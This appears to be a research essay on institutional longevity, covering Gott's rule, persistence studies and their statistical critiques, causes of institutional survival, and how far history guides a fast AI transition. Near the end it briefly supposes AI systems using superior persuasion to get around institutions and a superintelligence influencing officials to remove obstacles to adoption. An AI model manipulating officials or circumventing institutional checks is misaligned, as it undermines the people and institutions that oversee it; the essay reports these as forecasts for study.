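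The rule implies a hazard of one divided by the present age, which is 0.11% a year for the university and 5.3% for the constitution. It also implies that half of all things that are T years old should last at least another T years. The Lindy effect, which the writer Nassim Taleb made popular, is similar. The longer a book or an idea has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue.

Gott's rule does well for constitutions and badly for companies when we compare it with the lifespan data.

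| Case | Gott's rule | Lifespan data |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution aged 18 reaches 50 | 0.36 | 0.38 (Elkins and colleagues) |
| Company listed for 2 years stays listed for 10 more | 0.17 | 0.56 (Daepp and colleagues) |
| Company listed for 20 years stays listed for 20 more | 0.50 | 0.31 (Daepp and colleagues) |
| Empire aged 300 reaches 600 | 0.50 | 0.37 (Ciliberti) |

Older institutions can be less likely to end than younger ones even if no institution gets safer with age. If half of a group has a constant 10% chance of ending each year and the other half 1%, the average at the start is 5.5%. After 50 years, nearly all the fragile institutions have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.1%. In this case, an institution's age is evidence of which half it belongs to.

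The rule can fail when the moment of observation or the example isn't chosen at random. A wedding guest sees a marriage in its first hour because the couple invited people to watch it begin, so the guest should not conclude that it will probably be over by the evening. The university example has the opposite problem, since people choose a 900-year-old university because it is so old. Some university has to be the oldest, and if all of them had the same constant hazard, we could learn nothing about its future from its age. The figure of 0.90 may be about right, but the rule can't establish it.

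We may also know something about how long such things usually last. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves gathered the ages of 24 dogs, picked the six that were over ten, and offered to bet Gott that each would die before it reached twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but Gott declined the bet.

Finally, conditions may change, either in one country or across a whole category. The 0.16 is of no use for a country whose voters have just elected an assembly to write a new constitution. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816 and found that 66 had died, most of them by violence, but that violent deaths became very rare after 1945. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have predicted many more conquests than took place. Advanced AI could raise or lower hazard rates at least as much.

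### One company, or companies in general

These figures are for particular organisations and documents, but the general kinds they belong to last much longer. Chinese emperors' reigns had a half-life of ten years between 221 BCE and 1911, and Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that they ended at a constant rate throughout, but the office of emperor lasted, with gaps, for more than two thousand years. The typical listed company disappears within a decade or so, but people have traded company shares since the early seventeenth century.

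A kind of institution outlasts any one example of it because people keep founding new ones. Without new entrants, 100 companies with a half-life of ten years would dwindle to one in about 66 years. The lifespan of a single institution is therefore a poor guide to the lifespan of its kind, which depends mainly on whether people still have a reason to found more. Guilds became rare once people no longer had a reason to found them, though some still exist.

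The difference matters to anyone who relies on an organisation for a long time. At a hazard of 5.8% a year, a listed company has about a 6% chance of still being listed in 50 years. If a contract names ten such companies and only one of them has to last, the chance rises to 43%. This assumes that the companies' fates are independent, which was not true of England's monasteries. If the contract instead lets a court appoint a successor whenever a company disappears, it can continue as long as the court and a suitable company exist at the time.

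## Do institutions and norms shape societies for centuries?

An institution can affect people long after it has ended, and a dataset of institutions' lifespans would miss this effect. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials in the Andes made villages inside a fixed boundary send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. The economist Melissa Dell compared places on either side of the old boundary and reported in "The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita" (2010) that households inside it still consumed about 25% less than households outside it.

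Dell's paper is a persistence study, one that statistically links a historical event or institution to outcomes generations later. Ten leading economics journals published 75 such studies between 2001 and 2020. If the effects they report are real and large, we could infer a good deal from a country's present institutions and norms about how it will fare after a transition to advanced AI. We could infer much less if the effects are small or spurious.

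### A cause, an outcome and a natural experiment

A persistence study measures something in the past and something in the present, and needs a reason to think that the first caused the second. A simple comparison is not enough, because climate or soil might have shaped both. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, in which some accident made the historical cause more likely in certain places and affected the modern outcome in no other way. Economists call the accident an instrument.

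The most famous instrument is the death rate among European colonists, which Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used in "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001). They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive and set up courts and property rights for themselves there, but set up institutions for extracting wealth where malaria and yellow fever killed many of them. In their account, rulers after independence kept these extractive institutions. For each of 64 former colonies, they had an estimate of settler mortality, a modern rating from 0 to 10 of how safe investors were from expropriation, and income per person in 1995. They argued that the old death rates affect income today only through institutions, because local adults were largely immune to the diseases that killed Europeans.

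The calculation is easiest to follow if we sort colonies into low and high mortality, and institutions into good and bad:

effect = (income gap between low- and high-mortality colonies) / (gap in the share with good institutions)

The actual study used the full range of both measures. It found that each additional point on the ten-point scale multiplied income by about 2.6. At that rate, the difference between Chile's and Nigeria's scores accounts for most of the elevenfold gap in their incomes.

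David Albouy published his objections to the mortality figures in 2012. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders, and the other 36 had one borrowed from elsewhere, sometimes on doubtful grounds. Some rates also came from soldiers on campaign, who died faster than soldiers in barracks. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became so weak that the bottom of the fraction was close to zero, and the estimated effect could have been almost anything. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that dropping more than half the countries was arbitrary, and that their results held after they capped the most extreme death rates. The cap deals well with extreme values but does less about the borrowed ones, because a country with a copied death rate adds little new evidence.

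The claim that mortality affected income only through today's institutions also has a problem. Good institutions in 1850 might have led to schools and railways that still raise income now, even if the institutions themselves later changed. Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp corrected for such other channels in 2021, and their estimate of the long-run effect of colonial institutions was two-thirds lower than the original.

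Bisin and Moro (2021) explain in *LATE for History* that even with perfect data and a valid instrument, the result might not apply to every colony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good institutions would raise income by 4 units in half of all colonies and by 1 unit in the rest, so the average gain is 2.5. Colonists build them in the high-gain colonies whatever the death rate, but in the low-gain ones only if few settlers die. Average income then rises by 2.5 units in low-mortality colonies and by 2 in high-mortality ones, a gap of 0.5. The gap in the share with good institutions is also 0.5, and the formula divides the first gap by the second, giving an effect of 1. If colonists instead built good institutions only where the gain was high and the death rate low, the formula would give 4. In both cases it measures the effect only in colonies where mortality determined whether good institutions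 were built. Bisin and Moro don't regard this as a refutation, since the effect is still causal. But it means nobody can assume that a reform in another country would bring the same gain.

### What parents hand down

Acemoglu and his co-authors argued that institutions themselves lasted. Other researchers think parents pass on attitudes or skills, which can outlast the institution that first produced them.

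In "The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa" (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon matched answers about trust from a 2005 survey in 17 African countries to estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each respondent's ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. People from the groups that lost the most were less likely to trust their relatives, neighbours and local council. Jaime Sevilla re-ran the analysis in *Persistence* (2021) and found that each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.19 standard deviations less trust, or 0.10 when he used distance from the coast as an instrumental variable.

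Distance from the coast is a questionable instrument because it also affects trade, disease and much else. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon looked at other continents and found that distance from the coast predicts trust only in Africa. Among the 43% of respondents who no longer lived where their ancestors had, the ancestors' exposure to the slave trade mattered about three times as much as the exposure of the place they lived in, so whatever lasted seems to have moved with them. Parents may have taught their children mistrust, but Sevilla points out another possibility, that slave traders captured the more trusting people and left the wary ones to have descendants.

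In "Persecution Perpetuated" (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared about 320 German towns that had Jewish communities during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. People in many of these towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Towns with a plague-era pogrom were about six percentage points more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth had no natural experiment. They treated the pogroms as a sign of existing local hatred, so their argument did not require the pogroms to have caused the later attacks.

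The antisemitism is hard to trace between the Middle Ages and the 1920s. Medieval pogroms do not reliably predict where the anti-Jewish riots of 1819 took place. They predict the Nazi vote in 1928, but not in 1933. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that antisemitism surfaces only in a crisis, and that the Nazis' later voters had other motives. Sevilla finds neither explanation convincing. The one about voters seems reasonable, because the party's share of the vote rose from under 3% to nearly 44% in those five years and it must have attracted many different people. The one about crises is weaker, because it could be used to explain almost any gap in the record. Voigtländer and Voth also found a weaker link in towns with more trade or immigration, but the sample is probably too small to establish this.

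After 1949, China's Communists confiscated the land of landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they tried to stop these families from passing on status in any other way. *Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, combines newly digitised archives with modern census and household survey data. It finds that the revolutions made people more equal in the short run, but that the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 17% more than other people. The 2020 version of the paper puts the gap at 16% and also finds that these grandchildren have over 11% more years of schooling. Because the families had lost their land, Alesina's team attributes the advantage to skills, values and ties among relatives.

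This covers only two generations. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) examines a longer case, the fall of the Ming dynasty. Elite families kept their standing through the change of regime, while the regions that suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. The families hit hardest seem to have turned toward careers through the civil service examinations, which the Qing kept. China's Communist government similarly restored university entrance examinations in 1977. In both cases, families may have recovered partly because the state still rewarded something they were good at teaching their children. If AI made that kind of schooling worth much less, the same families might not recover.

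### Neighbouring places are not independent

The most damaging criticism of persistence studies is that nearby places are not independent observations. Neighbouring towns share soil, weather, rulers and religion, so data from 250 towns may provide no more information than data from a dozen places far apart. A researcher who treats the towns as independent will be far too confident in the results.

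Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how often unrelated data can look significant when nearby places are similar. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Nearby towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. Then they computed the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant when the t-statistic is above about 2, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. Here it was above 2 in 38% of simulations and above 4 in 8%. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5, and their defenders had thought that no amount of picking and choosing could produce values that high.

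Morgan Kelly had been making this argument for several years. *The standard errors of persistence* (2019) took 27 published studies and replaced the historical variable in each with random noise that clustered on the map in the same way. In most cases the noise predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. *Understanding Persistence* (2020) added simple controls for regional trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

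Conley and Kelly then re-ran a leading result from each of 30 studies. The median p-value in the originals was 0.002, meaning that if there were no effect, a link at least that strong would turn up by chance only two times in a thousand. After they corrected for trends and clustering, only two of the 30 p-values were below the usual threshold of 0.05. The corrected p-value was 0.34 for colonial institutions, 0.58 for the slave trade and trust, 0.19 for the mita and 0.07 for the German pogroms.

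Voth (2021), in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, reviewed and disputed earlier versions of this criticism, and Kelly responded with the newer tests. Voth accepts part of the wider complaint and wants his colleagues to stop the "ritualistic invocation of cultural mechanisms" and take explanations such as economic geography seriously. His own study of Germany had already tried to account for location by matching each town that had a pogrom to a nearby one that did not. Sevilla found no sign of leftover clustering in the study's result on 1920s violence, which may be why it did better than most in Conley and Kelly's test.

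The result on trust in Africa has a more specific weakness, which is that it depends on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, as Kelly noticed. When Sevilla removed them, the causal estimate fell from 0.10 to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. He first counted this against the study. After a colleague objected to leaving out Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, he decided that these respondents, a quarter of the sample, could not be outliers, and his confidence in the study rose. He is right that they belong in the data, but if the effect disappears in the other countries, it is safer to call it a finding about part of West Africa than about the continent.

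Conley and Kelly's test is strict. In most of the studies they divided the map into only four large blocks, which means a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant, so real effects of moderate size could easily fail the test. They acknowledge that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their criticism applies much less to the Chinese study, which compares families instead of places.

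### The centuries in between

Most persistence studies compare conditions at two dates and skip the time between them. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, criticize this "compression of history". They think researchers often overlook "anti-persistence", where people changed or abandoned the institution that was supposed to have lasted. For example, they found in earlier work that the effect of the mita in Peru on population had faded by the late seventeenth century, as villagers found ways to resist it, such as moving away.

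Dell, however, traced the effect over time through land ownership and public works. Mita districts had fewer large landowners, and today they have worse road connections and more subsistence farmers. Both accounts could be correct, because a district can regain its population without getting better roads. Dell's approach is the best reply to the complaint about skipped history, but it needs records from several periods, which many studies don't have.

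Later events can also determine whether an old institution matters at all. In a second paper, "Reversal of Fortune" (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found that colonies that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today. They attribute this reversal to colonial institutions, but it happened only when industry spread in the nineteenth century. Bisin and Moro conclude that the institutions and the Industrial Revolution together caused the growth. The difference in institutions had little visible effect on income for centuries, until a new technology made it important. Advanced AI could also make institutional differences important when they hardly matter now.

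### How large are the effects?

The Forethought Foundation wanted to check seven papers that the philosopher William MacAskill was thinking of citing in a book about the long-term future. Sevilla reviewed them for the foundation and expressed their main results in a common unit.

| Historical cause and later outcome | Correlation | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| African slave exports, income per person | −0.49 | −0.36 (very imprecise) |
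| African slave exports, trust | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Ancestors' use of the plough, women in paid work | −0.32 | −0.78 (very imprecise) |
| Time under the medieval Western Church, individualism | 0.49 | none |
| Plague-era pogroms, attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 0.11 | none |
| Medieval trading ports in South Asia, Hindu–Muslim riots | −0.17 | −0.16 (very imprecise) |
| Medieval self-government in Italian cities, medals for resisting fascism | 0.37 | 0.11 |

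Sevilla got an average of about 0.28 for the correlations and 0.11 for the causal estimates, ignoring their signs. The unit is standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the cause, where a standard deviation measures how spread out a set of values is. On a bell curve, a region whose historical exposure is one standard deviation above average ranks higher than 84% of regions. With an effect of 0.28, we should expect its modern outcome to be higher than that of about 61% of regions. With 0.11, the figure is about 54%, hardly different from the 50% we would expect if we knew nothing about its history.

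People often misread these numbers as the share of modern variation that history explains. Even Sevilla's online summary has "~28% of variation", though the full paper correctly has 28% of a standard deviation. With a single cause, the share explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.28 explains about 8% of the variation and a correlation of 0.11 about 1%. These percentages are rough because the studies also control for other variables, but the misreading overstates the share several times over.

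Both averages are probably too high as a guide to history in general. MacAskill's seven papers were not a random sample, and Sevilla took from each one the result that best survived his checks. Because the averages ignore signs, random errors add to them instead of cancelling out. The causal average has a standard error of only 0.02, but nearly all its weight comes from the results on African trust and Italian medals. The medals result is Sevilla's own addition to the original study, and he says he is not yet convinced by it.

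Effects also tend to shrink when researchers compare people who live in more similar conditions. The link between the medieval Church and individualism is 0.49 across countries, 0.12 among the children of immigrants in Europe and 0.03 across European regions. For the plough, it falls from 0.32 across countries to 0.01 among the daughters of immigrants in the United States. This suggests that any effect of the plough comes mostly from where women live, not from what their mothers taught them. We also don't know how quickly such effects fade. In the seven papers, older causes do not have smaller effects than recent ones, but seven very different cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

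The best-supported conclusion is that some historical differences between groups leave small traces for generations, and perhaps for centuries. Persistence studies find these traces by comparing places or families that differ, so they measure only relative position. If trust doubled in every African country, people whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade could still be the least trusting, and researchers would find the same effect as before. Nor can these studies detect a norm that has lasted equally well everywhere.

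An effect can therefore still be detectable after nearly everything else has changed. Between the Black Death and the 1920s, German towns gained printing, Protestantism, railways and the vote, and lost their guilds and princes. A link between the two outbreaks of violence remains, but Sevilla's version of the analysis, including other variables such as population, accounts for only about 5% of the differences between towns in the 1920s.

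## Why do some institutions survive large changes?

Economists and political scientists have proposed five main causes of institutional survival: the difficulty of leaving a shared standard, the power of those who benefit from the institution, expectations about what others will do, customs learned from parents, and gradual adaptation. Many institutions depend on several of these at once, and we can't tell from lifespans or correlations alone why a particular institution lasted. The reason matters because each cause works only under certain conditions, and advanced AI could end some of those conditions.

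### Increasing returns

The top row of letters on most English-language keyboards begins with Q, W, E, R, T and Y. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners settled on this order in the 1870s, probably to stop the metal bars of their typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David explained in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) how the layout remained in use after that machine was gone. When typists began to type by touch in the 1880s, they benefited from learning the layout that most offices had, and offices benefited from buying the machines that most typists could use. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive to the next buyer, an effect economists call increasing returns. QWERTY is also a standard example of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. A different layout with an early lead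 might have become the standard in the same way.

David thought the world had ended up with an inferior keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the Second World War, in which typists who retrained on a rival layout designed by August Dvorak repaid the cost within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), arguing that Dvorak had probably run the Navy experiments himself and that a 1956 government study had found no benefit from retraining. They also thought that if switching were worth much, some company would make money by organising it.

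Both sides accept that switching is hard. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that increasing returns can protect a standard from a slightly better rival, but poor evidence that they can protect it from a much better one. Most of the remaining difficulty is relearning how to type. Anyone can change the layout of a phone's keyboard in its settings, but few people do. QWERTY's protection depends on this difficulty, which would disappear if people stopped typing, or if software could convert everything from one standard to another with almost no effort or expense.

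The political scientist Paul Pierson applied increasing returns to government in a 2000 paper. He had earlier studied why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher struggled to cut welfare programmes, and found that more and more people had planned their lives around the programmes. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, consider this too vague, because a programme can become a worse deal and still gain support. A state pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children to look after them. Over time there are more pensioners for each worker, so contributors get less for their money, but more voters depend on the pension and will defend it.

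### Power

Pensioners can defend their pensions because they can vote. In general, people who benefit from a rule can often use what they gain from it to keep it in place. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2021), in *Institutional change and institutional persistence*, model this with several groups, each of which has a favourite policy. A group's payoff in each period is

payoff = −(p − b)² + a

where p is the actual policy, b is the policy the group likes best, and a is what it gains directly from the current institutions, for example through a stronger economy. The institutions determine which group decides, and that group chooses both the policy and the next period's institutions. If no other institutions would give it a larger a, it changes nothing, and the same thing happens in every later period.

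Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landowning elite is in charge and has its favourite policy. If it shared power, policy would move two units away from that favourite, and the elite would lose 4. If sharing power also brought it an economic gain of 5, a short-sighted elite would agree, since it would come out 1 ahead. But the new voters might then extend the vote further and move policy three units from the elite's favourite. The elite's loss would rise to 9, leaving it 4 worse off than before the reform in every later period. An elite that cares much about the future would therefore refuse the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues call this strategic stability. They suggest that rulers in countries such as Belarus and Uzbekistan may have avoided deep economic reforms because they saw what happened to the Soviet leaders, who planned a limited reform and lost the whole system.

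A new law sometimes changes little because it changes legal power but not actual power. Legal (de jure) power is what the formal rules grant, such as a vote. Actual (de facto) power is the ability to get one's way through wealth, organisation or force. After the American Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 made it illegal to deny anyone the vote because of race. But the large planters of the South were still rich and well organised, and once federal troops had left, they and their allies took back control. They preserved much of what slavery had given the planters by forcing Black workers into low-paid plantation labour, and they used devices such as literacy tests to keep them from voting. In Louisiana, the number of Black registered voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

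Elites preserve the rules they benefit from only while they can defend them and still prefer them to the alternatives. A new technology can weaken their ability to defend a rule by making their land, labour or weapons less valuable, or change their preference by making another arrangement far more profitable. Elites may also give up a rule because they fear a revolution, which Acemoglu and colleagues think was a major reason for the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe.

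### Self-enforcing rules

Some rules need very little enforcement because each party finds it worthwhile to keep them as long as it expects the others to do so. These rules are called self-enforcing. Swedes, for example, drove on the left until 1967, even though their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking awkward. We can treat the choice of side as a game between two drivers, A and B, who meet on a road. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

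| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A thinks B will keep left with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from keeping left and 4(1 − q) from keeping right. Left is better when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the payoff from both keeping right rose from 4 to 9, the threshold would rise only to 75%. Swedish drivers were nearly certain that others would keep left, so none of them would have had reason to switch alone, even to a far better rule. In a 1955 referendum, 83% voted against changing sides. Parliament later decided to change anyway, and everyone switched on the same morning in September 1967.

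Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people keep following an old rule after conditions have changed. People can't observe everything that matters, so past behaviour is their best guide to what others will do. They don't have enough attention to reconsider every habit. And they may fail to agree on a new rule even if everyone would gain from one.

Some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, hold because no one gains by breaking them alone. Others, including many about property, hold only because people would lose more than they gained by breaking them, and following such a rule may gradually change that balance. This happened in medieval Genoa. From 1096 the city's main clans governed together, and each kept the peace because it feared the others' soldiers. Peace helped trade grow, and trade made control of the city more valuable, so each clan had more to gain by breaking the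 peace.

Suppose a clan has a 30% chance of seizing a prize worth 100. It can expect to win 30, so it stays at peace if it would lose 40 by fighting. If trade doubles the prize to 200, the clan can expect to win 60 and has a reason to attack. But from 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa was trying to regain control of northern Italy, which made it more dangerous for the clans to fight each other. If this raised the losses from fighting by 30, to 70, peace was still the better choice. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor's attention away, and a long civil war began in Genoa.

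Greif and Laitin call features such as the city's wealth and the clans' strength quasi-parameters. People treat them as fixed from day to day, although the institution slowly changes them. A rule is self-reinforcing if these changes allow it to hold in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. People may go on obeying a self-undermining rule until a modest shock ends it. This is a problem for forecasts based on age alone, such as those from Gott's rule, because a self-undermining institution becomes more fragile as it ages.

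In 1194 the clans agreed to a new system. They hired an outsider, called the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers, and paid him at the end of his term. This gave him a reason to stop any clan from taking over, because a clan that controlled the city would have no reason to pay him. The system kept order for a time, but the clans continued to arm themselves and build networks of supporters, and eventually it failed too.

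In Venice, by contrast, the clans shared the gains from trade more evenly, so each had more to lose from fighting the others as trade grew. For this reason, Greif and Laitin regard Venice's government as self-reinforcing. But Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that a small group of very rich merchants blocked political and economic competition there from 1297. Venice's stability may therefore have depended a good deal on these merchants' power as well as on shared expectations.

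A self-enforcing rule lasts while everyone expects the others to comply and nobody gains by breaking it alone. Such a rule could break down if one party became so strong that it no longer needed to fear retaliation.

### Customs learned from parents

Cooks in much of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash before they mash it. This releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. Nobody knew this when the custom arose, but people who copied their parents avoided the disease anyway. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested the idea that such copying is more common where conditions change little from one generation to the next.

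In their model, the right action gives a payoff of β and the wrong one −β. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation for free, while other people pay a cost κ to find out what is right. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which the old action is as likely to be wrong as right. If everyone copied, nobody would notice a shock, so copying pays only while enough other people are learning. The population settles where both types do equally well, and the share of traditionalists is then

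x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

or zero if Δ is greater than κ/β. With β = 10 and κ = 4, the share is 83% when the chance of a shock is 10%, 36% when it is 30%, and zero when it reaches 40%. Cheaper learning also weakens tradition. If κ falls from 4 to 2 and the chance of a shock stays at 10%, the share falls from 83% to 56%.

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence. They calculated the average temperature in each place for each of 70 generations between 500 and 1900, measured how much these averages varied, and matched the results to where the ancestors of people alive today had lived. Across 74 countries, people whose ancestors' climate was one standard deviation less stable rated tradition 0.36 standard deviations less important in surveys, on average. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the figure was only 0.05.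 The gap is smaller on the survey's six-point scale, at 0.20 points versus 0.08, because individuals' answers vary much more than national averages do.

They also tested whether customs themselves lasted. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, the share of women in paid work in 1970 predicted the share in 2012 well, but it had no predictive power in the least stable country. Among children of immigrants to the United States, those whose ancestors had lived with more instability were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home. The pattern for language was similar among the Indigenous peoples of the United States and Canada.

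In *Understanding cultural persistence and change* (2024), Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues compared the published descriptions of the tests on individuals with the computer code and reported 26 coding mistakes. After they corrected the ones they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Giuliano and Nunn replied in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024) that their tables were correct and that most of the supposed mistakes were choices about whom to include.

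The largest disagreement is over whether to include people outside metropolitan areas. Bertoli's team would exclude them because the data don't identify exactly where they live. Giuliano and Nunn have the better argument, since this would remove most of the Native Americans, but they concede that the exclusion makes some of their results on Indigenous languages much weaker. The corrected tables still show one important result, that parents who speak a foreign language are less likely to pass it on if their ancestors' climate was unstable. The replication did not cover the comparison of 74 countries, which has the usual weakness that neighbouring countries are not independent.

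Customs last in this way if parents' experience is still useful to their children and it is hard for the children to find out independently what works. Faster change would make parents' experience less useful, and a cheap, reliable adviser would make it easier to find out what works without relying on custom.

### Adaptation

People can also keep an institution going by changing parts of it. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complain that scholars tend to either understate such changes or treat them all as minor adjustments that keep the existing system running. They argue that a long series of small changes can transform an institution without a collapse.

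An institution can survive while changing through layering, in which reformers add new rules to old ones they can't easily repeal. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog post summarising a book on the subject, gives an example from France in the 1980s. French social security relied mainly on contributions from workers and employers, and it did little for people who had never had steady work. The government left it in place and added social assistance beside it, including a tax-funded minimum income from 1988. Reformers didn't have to defeat the old system's defenders, but a new layer that grows faster than the old one can eventually become more important.

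Institutions can also survive through conversion, in which people put an old body or rule to a new use. Thelen described a case in *How Institutions Evolve* (2004). In 1897 the German government gave craftsmen's organisations authority over apprenticeships, partly to strengthen small craftsmen as a conservative counterweight to the labour movement. Trade unions later helped run the system, and it came to train skilled workers for large industrial firms.

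Adaptation is the easiest of the five causes to claim after the fact, because almost any institution that has kept its name can be said to have adapted. It better explains why institutions keep their form than why they keep their function. It also requires someone with the authority to make changes and enough time to see what works. Capoccia, a political scientist, points out that the people in charge of an institution may control when reforms happen, which lets them steer, delay or prevent gradual change. If conditions changed within a few years, even willing reformers might act too late.

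AI could put pressure on all five conditions, though not necessarily at the same time or in the same country.

| Cause | Condition | AI development that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Leaving a standard costs users more than they would gain from a better one | AI that cheaply converts software, records and contracts from one standard to another |
| Power | Those who benefit from the rules still want them and can defend them | AI that replaces the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need |
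| Self-enforcing rules | Each party expects the others to comply and does worse by breaking the rule alone | A lead in AI so large that one company or state need not fear retaliation |
| Customs learned from parents | Parents' experience is still useful, and independent learning is costly | Several large changes within one generation, or AI advisers that people trust more than their parents |
| Adaptation | Somebody has the authority and the time to change the rules | AI that changes work faster than parliaments and courts can respond, even with AI to help them |

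## Is history a guide to a change as large and fast as advanced AI?

In every change historians have studied, people did the work and made the decisions, and most took decades or longer. Advanced AI could differ in both respects. How much we can learn from the past therefore depends on how quickly AI changes society, and on whether people are still in charge while it does.

### Who sets the pace?

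The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide the process into four steps. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is one person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require changes to firms, laws and social norms. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention alone doesn't speed up the rest, just as better dynamos did little for factories that still ran on shafts and belts.

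Their main evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare, such as assessing the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is caution, because tools can fail in practice. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

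*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later clarification of the thesis, expects AI to have profound effects, many of them unpredictable, even though it calls the technology "normal". It argues that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, though the cost of not modernising it is enormous. The guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

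The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A doctor who wants help from AI can ask a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys asked different questions, and the gap between their results shows how much a figure for "use" depends on what is counted.

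The two sides also disagree about whether AI has to learn slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how many cars they could test at each stage. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It concludes that today's AI systems need too many examples, a weakness that developers might fix.

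The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies use their own systems to build much better ones, they could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before most hospitals have updated their software. The superintelligence could then help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think no improvement in an AI system's design can overcome such obstacles. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap because an army that fears a rival has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

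One of their predictions already looks doubtful. They expected AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests, but this kind of persuasive skill could help an AI system get around an institution.

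### A century in a decade

Invention could speed up enormously even if most institutions adopt AI slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This means everything that people would have developed by about 2125 at the rate of the last hundred years.

Their argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while Forethought, their research organisation, estimates that AI's cognitive labour grows more than twentyfold a year. AI's faster growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. But if people and AI systems each do one unit of research, and the AI part then grows twentyfold in a year, the total rises from 2 units to about 21. According to their announcement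 of the paper, very rapid progress should follow even if AI systems don't improve themselves and developers stop increasing the computing power they use.

The argument is weakest in its step from research effort to working technology. Twenty times as much thinking won't produce twenty times as many new drugs if each drug still needs years of trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be fastest in mathematics and computer science and would lag in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

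To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this version of history, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

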